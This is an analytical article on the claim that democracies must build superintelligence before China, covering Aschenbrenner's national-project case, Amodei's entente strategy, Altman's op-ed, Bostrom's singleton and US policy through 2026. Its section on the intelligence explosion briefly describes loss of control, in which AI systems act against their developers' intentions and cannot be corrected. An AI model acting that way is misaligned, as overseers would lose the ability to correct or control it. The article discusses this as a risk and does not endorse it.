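# The argument that democracies must reach superintelligence first to secure a free future

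## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The argument that democracies must reach superintelligence first gained a wide audience in the United States in 2024, as part of the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. It runs roughly as follows. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in practically every cognitive field, would give its owner overwhelming economic and military power. Somebody will build it soon, whatever any single country decides. If the United States and its allies build it first, they can use that power to keep the world free, perhaps for a very long time, but if the Chinese Communist Party does, it can subdue its rivals and make its own rule impossible to overthrow.

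Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, made the best-known case that democracies must reach superintelligence first in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, followed with a newspaper column in July. In October Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage in AI and then use military superiority and shared benefits to draw in other countries. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark's attack on this plan, reports that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, call it the "entente", while others privately prefer "hegemony" or "crush China". By September 2026 Donald Trump was saying that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark that Kumari (2026) quotes from Reuters in *AI slow down*.

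The argument conflates reaching superintelligence first with being much stronger, staying much stronger and determining how the world is governed from then on. It is hard to say what would have to be true for a lead of months or years to settle the long-term future.

### What the technology would have to be

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence would be considerably more capable. Aschenbrenner pictures it as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the smartest human scientist, and his claims about military dominance depend mainly on them.

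Amodei prefers his own term, *powerful AI*. His definition, which he first gave in 2024 and repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), is unusually specific. It describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, from biology to writing, and can use a computer in every way a remote worker can. The model can work unsupervised on tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

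Much of the power in this picture comes from the number of copies and their speed. No single copy has to be beyond human comprehension, and Amodei allows that the physical world may slow them all down, since a cell culture grows no faster when the scientist thinks faster. So powerful AI could arrive without superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense, and evidence that powerful AI is close is only weak evidence that superintelligence is. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei thinks powerful AI is likely if the *scaling laws* hold for another year or two. These laws are the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers add computing power. Amodei is well placed to judge, but he also runs a company that sells the models.

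AI might advance from AGI to superintelligence through an *intelligence explosion*, the rapid progress that results when AI systems take over the work of human AI researchers. Because the AI runs as many fast copies, the research speeds up. The research then produces a better AI, which is also a better researcher, and the cycle repeats.

The idea matters here because the cycle could turn a small head start into a large one. Suppose one country enters it six months before another. At an ordinary pace, that lead would mean a somewhat better model. In a fast cycle, the same six months might bring progress that used to take years, and the leading country could keep pulling away. Amodei calls this the risk of a "runaway advantage". He wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on the next generation. By September, according to The Indian Express'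 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), the growing use of AI to build its own successors had become one of his reasons for wanting slower progress. Still, AI that helps engineers work faster is some way from AI that does the engineering without them, and nobody yet knows how fast the cycle would run without people.

An intelligence explosion would also make the danger of *loss of control* arise sooner. This is an outcome in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them. A country that reached superintelligence first but lost control of it would gain nothing from being first.

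The American head start comes largely from hardware. Training a frontier model and running millions of copies of it both take enormous numbers of specialised chips. This capacity is called *compute*. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most capable chips, and firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply much of the manufacturing, memory and machinery. The US government, with some of its allies, restricts the sale to China of the best chips and the equipment for making them, through rules known as *chip export controls*.

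Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind the controls. More compute gives better models. It also lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. Once models help design their successors, that work will use compute too. Anthropic therefore expects an advantage in chips to grow into a "durable lead" in AI. It acknowledges that Chinese laboratories get around the controls by exploiting loopholes in the rules and by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, since the laboratories they hold back are its competitors.

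### Lead, decisive advantage, durable advantage, lock-in

A country's *lead* is how much earlier it reaches a given level of AI capability than another country. The faster capabilities are improving, the more superiority a given lead provides. This is why Aschenbrenner can treat a few months as possibly decisive during an intelligence explosion, though the same few months would mean little in a decade of slow progress.

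A *decisive advantage* is enough superiority to impose one's will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. That is a very demanding standard. The United States has had the strongest armed forces in the world for decades but still cannot dictate terms to Russia, because Russia could answer an attack by destroying American cities. Aschenbrenner accepts the standard and thinks superintelligence would probably meet it. Amodei is less sure and thinks nuclear deterrence might hold against a country of geniuses, though he is not confident that it would.

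A *durable advantage* is superiority that lasts even after rivals have had time to catch up. Rivals can copy or steal the leader's work, outspend the leader, or make the same discoveries later, so an advantage that looks crushing in its first year may not last.

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs in which a political order or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change, possibly for ever.

The history of the spreadsheet shows that being first doesn't guarantee dominance, that dominance doesn't guarantee lasting dominance, and that even decades of dominance don't guarantee lock-in. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. While it had no serious competitor, being first was hard to distinguish from being dominant. Lotus 1-2-3 appeared in 1983 and soon overtook it, becoming dominant without having been first. Microsoft's Excel displaced Lotus in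 the 1990s and has stayed dominant for some thirty years, but its position isn't locked in, because its customers could leave if something better came along.

Unlike a software firm, a dominant country can use force to stay dominant, which favours the argument. The step from a decisive advantage to a durable one therefore deserves close examination, but the argument still depends on it.

Lock-in describes a political order, while the other terms describe how countries stand relative to one another. It can happen without any country holding a decisive advantage. Amodei considers a world of several autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which no bloc can overpower the others and each uses AI to repress its own people so thoroughly that they could hardly ever overthrow it. A decisive advantage also need not lead to lock-in, since a country might hold one for some years,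 do little with it, and lose it.

Proponents of the argument are not always careful with the phrase "lock in". Anthropic hopes to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, by which it means securing that lead by 2028. When Aschenbrenner writes of a dictator locking in power, he means permanently, which is a far larger claim. Anthropic also has reservations about the word "race" because it thinks the word wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It expects a continuing contest, whereas Trump's four words make sense only if there is a finish line.

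A leading power could try to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting result through a *settlement*, an agreement or set of rules that it obtains from its rivals while it is ahead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China such a deal once American victory is clear. A settlement is attractive because its rules might outlast the superiority that produced them, but its advocates must separately show that the rules would keep working once the losing side is no longer weak.

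### Bostrom's two definitions

Some of this vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder achieve complete world domination. The definition doesn't specify whether the holder would use these advantages that way, or how long the opportunity would last.

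Nearly a decade earlier, Bostrom (2005) had described in *What is a Singleton?* where such an advantage might lead. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, but it need not be a government. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify if nothing could threaten it, and so might a moral code that spread everywhere and that people had reason to enforce on one another. A singleton could also contain as many conflicting aims as a liberal democracy does.

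Bostrom also described how a lead could turn into a singleton. An agency with a decisive lead, gained for instance through a breakthrough in AI, could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies on which its security depends. The leader has to choose to do this, so anyone who wants the democracies' advantage to last in this way must also want them to hold other countries back for as long as necessary.

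He thought that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", but only if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent any internal challenge from emerging. Relying on such tools would be coherent for a dictatorship but odd for a free society, which is not supposed to use them on its own citizens.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and he saw real benefits in one, including an end to arms races. He worried, though, that a bad singleton would ruin the whole of civilisation. When a badly run state is one of many, rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology comes in, and its reformers can point to better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would face none of this outside pressure to improve.

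Whether victorious democracies would amount to a singleton depends on how they used their victory. The coalition Amodei proposed in June 2026 would leave every member state full authority over its own affairs, which seems to rule out a single agency at the top. But the coalition would be much closer to a singleton if it could contain every outside government indefinitely.

### Why longtermists care

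*Longtermists* hold that the distant future deserves great weight in moral decisions, chiefly because far more people may live then than are alive now. This view is usually hard to act on, because legislatures repeal laws, empires break up, and after a few centuries it can be impossible to tell what difference a decision made. Lock-in would be an exception, because an order that nobody could undo would shape everything after it. The years in which it formed would then matter more than almost any others. This is why longtermists have taken an interest in the argument, even though it concerns near-term matters such as chips and military budgets.

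The same reasoning should make longtermists nervous even about a democratic victory. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and he trusts experiment, competition and the correction of errors. If so, people's ability to change their minds is worth securing, and a democratic victor that made its present convictions permanent would destroy that ability. Keeping the world free forever would be an unusual kind of lock-in that fixed a few rules firmly and left nearly everything else open.

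### The main texts

The argument took shape between June 2024 and January 2025, and Amodei and his company returned to it in 2026.

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*, the case for an American lead and a national project to keep it.
- July 2024: Altman, "Who Will Control the Future of AI?", a *Washington Post* column calling for a US-led coalition.
- October 2024: Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, on the benefits of powerful AI, with the entente strategy as its political plan.
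- January 2025: Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, "Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage", in the *Wall Street Journal*.
- January 2025: Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model.
- January 2026: Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the risks of powerful AI, including its abuse by democracies.
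- May 2026: Anthropic, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, on keeping the lead in chips and models.
- June 2026: Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which restates the coalition plan and adds binding safety tests.
- September 2026: Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow the growth of AI capabilities, provided that China does not overtake.

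## Aschenbrenner's case for a national superintelligence project

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He predicts AGI by 2027, then an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence by 2030. He draws political conclusions from this forecast in two chapters, "The Free World Must Prevail" and "The Project". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, notes that he was also raising money for an investment fund built on the same forecast. This is a reason to check his reasoning carefully, but not to reject it.

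### A century of weapons in ten years

Once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, a country could set billions of AIs to work on weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks they could match the military progress of the twentieth century in less than ten years. At that pace, an army would go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later. A rival two or three years behind would be fighting with obsolete equipment, as Iraq did in 1991, and he thinks even its nuclear weapons would probably not protect it.

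In Aschenbrenner's account, the country that leads in superintelligence would have far more weapons than its rivals, as well as better ones. He expects AI to solve robotics, so that robots can staff the factories that make more robots, and he finds it plausible that economic growth would reach tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30 percent a year becomes nearly fourteen times larger in a decade, while one growing at 3 percent becomes about a third larger.

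Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. If the friction is mostly in factories and on test ranges, thinking faster won't remove it. An AI might design an aircraft in a day, but someone would still have to build and fly it. If that takes years, a country that is months ahead in AI may be ahead only in designs.

### How China could catch up

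Aschenbrenner doesn't regard the American lead as safe. He thinks China could outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms.

China could already make 7-nanometre chips in 2024, the same generation that Nvidia used for its A100. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's equivalent was two to three times worse for the money, and he thought China could afford the difference. Making the processor accounts for less than 5 percent of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a datacentre, so even tripling the manufacturing cost would add little to the total. He expected electricity to be a tighter constraint than chips. The largest cluster he foresaw would need 100 gigawatts, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has altogether.

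Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and he expected Western laboratories to be well ahead in them. That lead might be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought the laboratories guarded their work so badly that Chinese intelligence could steal it, since one person could explain the main ideas to another in an hour-long call. Spies could also copy a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. If they stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion and, by taking fewer precautions, finish first.

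Anthropic attributes most of the American advantage to chips, which are hard to steal in quantity. Aschenbrenner also praises the export controls, but he attributes much more of the advantage to secrets. If he is right, a theft could erase most of the United States' lead overnight, and building faster wouldn't help, because the thief would get whatever the United States had built. He therefore most urgently demands that the laboratories improve their security.

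Some of what Aschenbrenner wrote about Chinese AI is now out of date. He wrote that Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American laboratories, that many were copies of American open releases, and that Chinese researchers had driven no recent key breakthroughs. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and published its weights and training method. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests only months after o1 appeared. Chinese companies went on to release many of the strongest open models, and American developers now build on them. Aschenbrenner also wondered why Washington did not restrict China's access to high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips, but it did so in December 2024.

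His warning against counting China out has held up much better. But DeepSeek caught up through its own engineering and, OpenAI alleged, by distilling American models. Neither method requires a spy inside a laboratory, so tighter security might have done little to stop DeepSeek.

### A dictatorship without an end

Dictators have always depended on soldiers willing to shoot and officials willing to carry out orders, any of whom could refuse or join a conspiracy. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would end this dependence. AI systems could use near-perfect lie detection to assess every citizen for signs of dissent. Robots that obeyed the dictator completely could police the streets and fight wars, so neither a coup nor an uprising could succeed. He writes that past dictatorships "were never permanent", but argues that one with superintelligence could be.

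Aschenbrenner's account covers rebellion better than succession, because he doesn't discuss the ruler's death. Franco ruled Spain for 36 years without being overthrown, but his system was dismantled soon after he died. For the regime to be permanent, either a line of heirs must want to continue it or the machines must keep enforcing the dead ruler's orders. Machines might do that more reliably than human officials have, but only if nobody who inherited control of them changed the orders.

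Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone. But he thinks the stakes are too high to take that chance, given its record, which includes the deaths under Mao, the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong.

Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know the right values, so he favors democracy because it lets people correct mistakes. He thinks a permanent dictatorship would be a disaster even under a well-meaning dictator, because nobody could correct the dictator's mistakes. For the same reason, he is uneasy about the winners of the race to superintelligence. He thinks anyone with such power would feel a "terrible temptation" to impose a grand plan on humanity, and he hopes the U.S. Constitution will restrain them.

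Aschenbrenner claims less permanence for a free order than for a tyranny. He describes the stakes as whether freedom and democracy can survive "for the next century and beyond". A dictator could lock in his power, whereas a free society that survived this danger would still face others. The difference makes sense, since people who are free to correct their mistakes are also free to make new ones. But it means that an American victory would close one route to permanent tyranny and leave others open. Showing that victory would keep the world free forever would require a further argument, which Aschenbrenner does not supply.

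### Two uses for a lead

Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly to win, and partly so that the leader can "cash in" some of it to make AI safe. During an intelligence explosion, developers might find they no longer understand their test results. They might need to stop for six months, or to move much of their compute from making models more capable to making them controllable.

This is why Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month one. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, while a country two months ahead would end the same pause four months behind. He expects that in such a close race the United States would almost certainly not pause, whatever the test results.

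The two uses of a lead compete, because each month spent on safety is a month less of superiority. A government that believed a few months could decide the world's future would find it very hard to give up six of them, even with a two-year lead. Still, the idea of using a lead to buy time for safety has lasted. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations.

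Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope that a treaty could give both countries time for safety without either having to be ahead. His objection is *breakout*, in which one party suddenly races to get what the treaty forbids. The arms agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so either would have gained little by secretly building a few hundred more. If both had disarmed completely, the first to build a handful in secret could have threatened the other with destruction. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would resemble complete disarmament. A party that secretly restarted its intelligence explosion might gain a decisive advantage within months, and since each side would know this about the other, both would be tempted to cheat first.

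Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would fail because a few months can be decisive, which is also why he considers the race so urgent. If a country that cheated needed several years to gain a decisive lead, the other side would have time to notice and respond. A treaty would then be more practical, and losing a few months would matter less.

Breakout also has to stay secret for a while. Nobody could hide the construction of a 100-gigawatt cluster, which would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States now generates. But a cheat might not have to build anything, because it could switch existing datacentres from serving ordinary customers to the forbidden research. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the computers were doing as well as where they were.

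Aschenbrenner would therefore leave any deal with China until the United States has clearly won.

### The Project

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will take charge of building superintelligence. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane course. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he writes. He expects Washington to behave as it did in early 2020, when officials played down Covid for weeks, but within a few more weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income.

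The Project need not involve literal nationalization, since the companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it. Aschenbrenner expects that the leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, and that a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join, on the model of the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb.

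Security is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a national project. He thinks no private company could withstand a full-scale effort by Chinese intelligence, because that would take vetting, monitoring and physical defences that only a state can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up such a programme, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories already.

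Aschenbrenner also fears that the chief executive of an AI company could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. He would rather trust the courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders, because these have restrained the American armed forces for more than two centuries. He says the special governance arrangements at AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

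This is in tension with his account of dictatorship. A general can refuse an illegal order because the president needs generals. If robot soldiers obey perfectly, as Aschenbrenner fears they would under a dictator, an American president would no longer need generals either. He proposes that the Senate confirm the Project's senior officials, and he wants Congress to be better informed than it was about the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out what the checks should be. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) makes one attempt, proposing seven features for a project under direct government control.

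### What Washington has done

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and datacentre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others. All twelve commissioners approved the report, but Congress has not created the programme.

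A year later Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His order of 24 November 2025, in the Federal Register, describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* explains that the Department of Energy is building a platform to speed up scientific research with AI. Nothing in the plan puts the government in charge of a race to superintelligence.

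The Genesis Mission is also small by Aschenbrenner's standards. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion after a year, and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the Manhattan Project's peak cost at 0.4 percent of national income, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. Both houses of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office.

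That refusal supports an early criticism of Aschenbrenner. *The AI guys meet national security*, an essay from June 2024, argues that he imagines a "political singularity", in which AI's potential becomes so obvious by 2027 that America's usual quarrels and regulations no longer get in the way. Aschenbrenner could reply that Congress was also slow in early 2020 before it suddenly acted, but legislators who won't provide $1.2 billion are far from providing trillions.

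The New Atlantis describes Stargate, the datacentre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, as a step towards the Project. The sums involved are certainly closer to the Project's scale, but Stargate is privately funded and controlled.

The government worked more closely with AI companies in 2026, almost entirely by agreement. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* reports an order under which developers may let officials examine new models for up to 30 days before release. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits, which Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies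 over regulating them.

Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter explain that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. An American official who mentions super intelligence may therefore be referring to existing AI, such as an ordinary chatbot.

Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The appointment of an intelligence chief is the closest thing yet to what Aschenbrenner predicted. But when the Justice Department set up its own task force in November, the attorney general said that American innovators would continue to power development, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence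 Task Force* (2026). At the end of October, Ackerman was still demanding a government takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until 2028, so it hasn't failed yet. It is hard to score because he allows for anything from defence contracts to nationalization. A merger of the laboratories or a move to a secure site would be much clearer evidence for it, but neither has happened.

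### The dispute over the timeline

Kannegieter's August 2024 article is still a useful criticism of "AGI by 2027", partly because events have since tested it. He argued that language models matched patterns without reasoning, and that making them larger would not change this. His evidence included ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule. The best model scored 43 percent, while the average person scored 84 percent.

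Six weeks later OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model trained to work through problems in steps. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5 percent. Kannegieter had doubted that working in steps would help much, and on this test he was wrong. He could still say that a high score on puzzles doesn't prove a model can do a researcher's job.

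Two of his other points have held up better. Much expert knowledge has never been written down, so a model cannot learn it from text. Small errors also accumulate over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot catch its errors has about a 37 percent chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake. Developers have partly solved both problems by training models on practice tasks and having them check their own work, but an AI that replaces human researchers would need more complete solutions.

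Kannegieter cared about the date because of what governments might do to meet it. If leaders believe the next three years will decide everything, they can justify nationalizing laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers. With ten more years, they could invest in safety research and build trust with China. Expert opinion has since moved towards Aschenbrenner. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who say superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, earlier than Aschenbrenner expected. But a government that acts on a short timeline still has to consider the consequences of its measures if the forecast is wrong.

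*The AI guys meet national security* raises a problem that would remain even if Aschenbrenner had the date right. Its author asks why a superintelligence would care about nationalities, and finds it odd that someone who expects an unrecognizable world should still worry chiefly about China. Aschenbrenner answers that controlling superintelligence is a hard but solvable problem. Whose orders the machines follow will matter a great deal if people solve it, but no humans will win the race if they don't.

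### The nuclear analogy

Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons throughout, and officials have begun to make the same comparison. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) cites his remark in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, where she criticizes the comparison. Governments have never released nuclear weapons to the public, but she points out that much of AI's potential harm comes from people misusing it after a company releases it.

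Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. The government kept the bombs, and private companies built power stations. Boeing likewise made bombers for the air force and then used what it had learned to build airliners. He expects civilian superintelligence to flourish in the same way once the most dangerous period has passed. With AI, though, the commercial industry came first. No company was selling atomic bombs in 1942, whereas a government that nationalized AI now would be taking over an industry that already has millions of users.

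Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and she sees a similar danger in chief executives who decide alone whether to release a powerful model. Aschenbrenner shares her worry about the executives, but he offers the government's control of nuclear weapons as the example to follow, and that system lets one person decide whether to launch.

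The Manhattan Project's security record is not reassuring either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949. Aschenbrenner can fairly say that a start-up would have kept the secret even less well. But the Soviet Union needed four years to turn what Fuchs gave it into a weapon, whereas anyone who stole a model's weights and had enough chips could run the model the same day.

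## Amodei's entente strategy and the executives' op-eds

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once the United States had clearly won. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essays, made such an offer part of the democracies' strategy for winning. Most of Amodei's essay is about what powerful AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. The political plan takes up a few paragraphs of a section called "Peace and governance", and Amodei calls it his "current guess" at the best approach.

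### Why AI would not favour democracy by itself

Amodei thinks AI will tend by its nature to improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect the same for peace or democracy. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". Dictators, unlike diseases, can use AI to fight back, and better surveillance and propaganda would help them in particular. He also points out that American officials expected trade to liberalize China as it grew richer, which didn't happen, and that many people thought the internet would undermine autocrats, when it may have helped them.

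The plan only works if AI is fairly neutral between democracy and dictatorship. If AI favoured democracy whoever built it, democracies would have little reason to hurry. If it strongly favoured dictatorship, building it first might not save them, since their own governments would hold the same tools. Amodei thinks AI could come to favour democracy everywhere, but only if democracies control the most powerful systems, so it matters a great deal who is ahead when powerful AI arrives.

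### The stick and the carrot

Under Amodei's entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would first seek a clear advantage in AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing the supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use this advantage both to build up military superiority, which he calls the stick, and to share the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, with a growing group of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy.

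As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated. Amodei hopes that eventually even the worst of them would be better off taking the same bargain. They would give up competing with the democracies and in return get all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

He compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which President Eisenhower offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries from 1953. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. AI might be safer to share, because the coalition could keep the models in its own datacentres and sell access that it could later withdraw. However, a country might also see the offer as a threat if its hospitals and banks would stop working when Washington withdrew access.

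It is also unclear why the rulers of a rival state would accept. The Chinese people would gain from new medicines and faster growth, but the Communist Party would have to remain permanently weaker than a coalition that promotes democracy. Amodei also wants democracies to supply people in autocracies with information and AI services that their governments cannot block. He imagines everyone carrying an AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. A government that depends on censorship would risk its survival by agreeing.

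Anthropic's description of the Chinese Communist Party makes agreement look even less likely. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that the party does not want coexistence with the United States and seeks "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies. If he is right, the offer to share AI's benefits might win over Brazil or Indonesia, but the coalition would have to rely on military superiority to deal with China. Amodei doesn't say how much superiority that would take, though he has since written that a nuclear deterrent might not be reliable against a "country of geniuses."

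If China refused, the coalition could still protect its members and share medicines with everyone else. But it would face a hostile nuclear power indefinitely, and it would have to stay ahead the whole time.

In a footnote, Amodei says that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that sets out roughly the same plan. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title. Two months after Amodei's essay, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, co-wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) for the Carnegie Endowment. The paper urged the United States to work hard with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI, but there is no sign that it is the one Amodei meant.

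Not all of RAND's researchers want to organize policy around winning, either. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say expressly that the strategy they propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* is not one for winning the race. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and to keep as many options open as it can.

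### "Eternal 1991"

Amodei writes that if the entente strategy worked, democracies "may be able to parlay" their lead in AI into a durable advantage. He says this could "optimistically" lead to an "eternal 1991". Early in 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in six weeks, and in December the Soviet Union broke up, leaving the United States without a serious rival. Francis Fukuyama had already suggested, in his 1989 essay "The End of History?", that liberal democracy no longer had a serious competitor as a way of organizing society. Amodei points out that liberal democracy's final triumph hasn't happened. It would happen in an eternal 1991, because democracies would keep the upper hand.

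Amodei uses the phrase to describe the best result of a strategy that might not work, not as a forecast. He immediately adds that this result would be very difficult to achieve. It would require close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, and extraordinarily good judgment about when to threaten and when to share.

The dominance that the United States gained in 1991 faded without anyone defeating it. Russia kept its nuclear weapons and later rebuilt its army, while China grew rich by trading with the United States and its allies. In 1994 the Western allies also dissolved CoCom, the committee they had used throughout the Cold War to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. To achieve an "eternal 1991", a coalition would have to keep chips from its rivals long after the danger seemed to have passed, and through every change of government in every member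 state.

Amodei's 2024 essay barely explains why democracies' superiority in AI would last when their superiority in 1991 didn't. A lead might last if AI helps to build better AI, so that the leader keeps pulling away, but in another footnote Amodei says he expects this effect to be smaller than readers might imagine. He thinks additional intelligence brings diminishing returns, because progress comes to depend on other things, such as how long experiments take. By that reasoning, a rival with somewhat less intelligent AI might not be much weaker. Yet three months later, he used AI's ability to help build better AI to explain how a lead might last.

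### Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman had made a simpler case in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. He described one future in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI around the world, and another in which authoritarian governments use AI to "cement and expand their power". He claimed there was "no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). Altman thought the American lead was far from guaranteed, because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the United States.

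Altman wanted better security to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data. He also wanted many more datacentres and power plants, clearer rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions to set norms for AI. Lockwood also quotes his proposal for an investment fund that countries could use to build up their computing capacity if they committed to "democratic AI protocols". The fund resembles Amodei's carrot, but Altman does not pair it with military superiority as a stick.

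Altman claims that leadership matters but doesn't claim that it would last. He comes closest to a claim about duration when he writes that infrastructure "is destiny". In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, he credits the early laying of fibre-optic cable with keeping the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. That was a commercial advantage, and it didn't prevent China from building its own internet industry.

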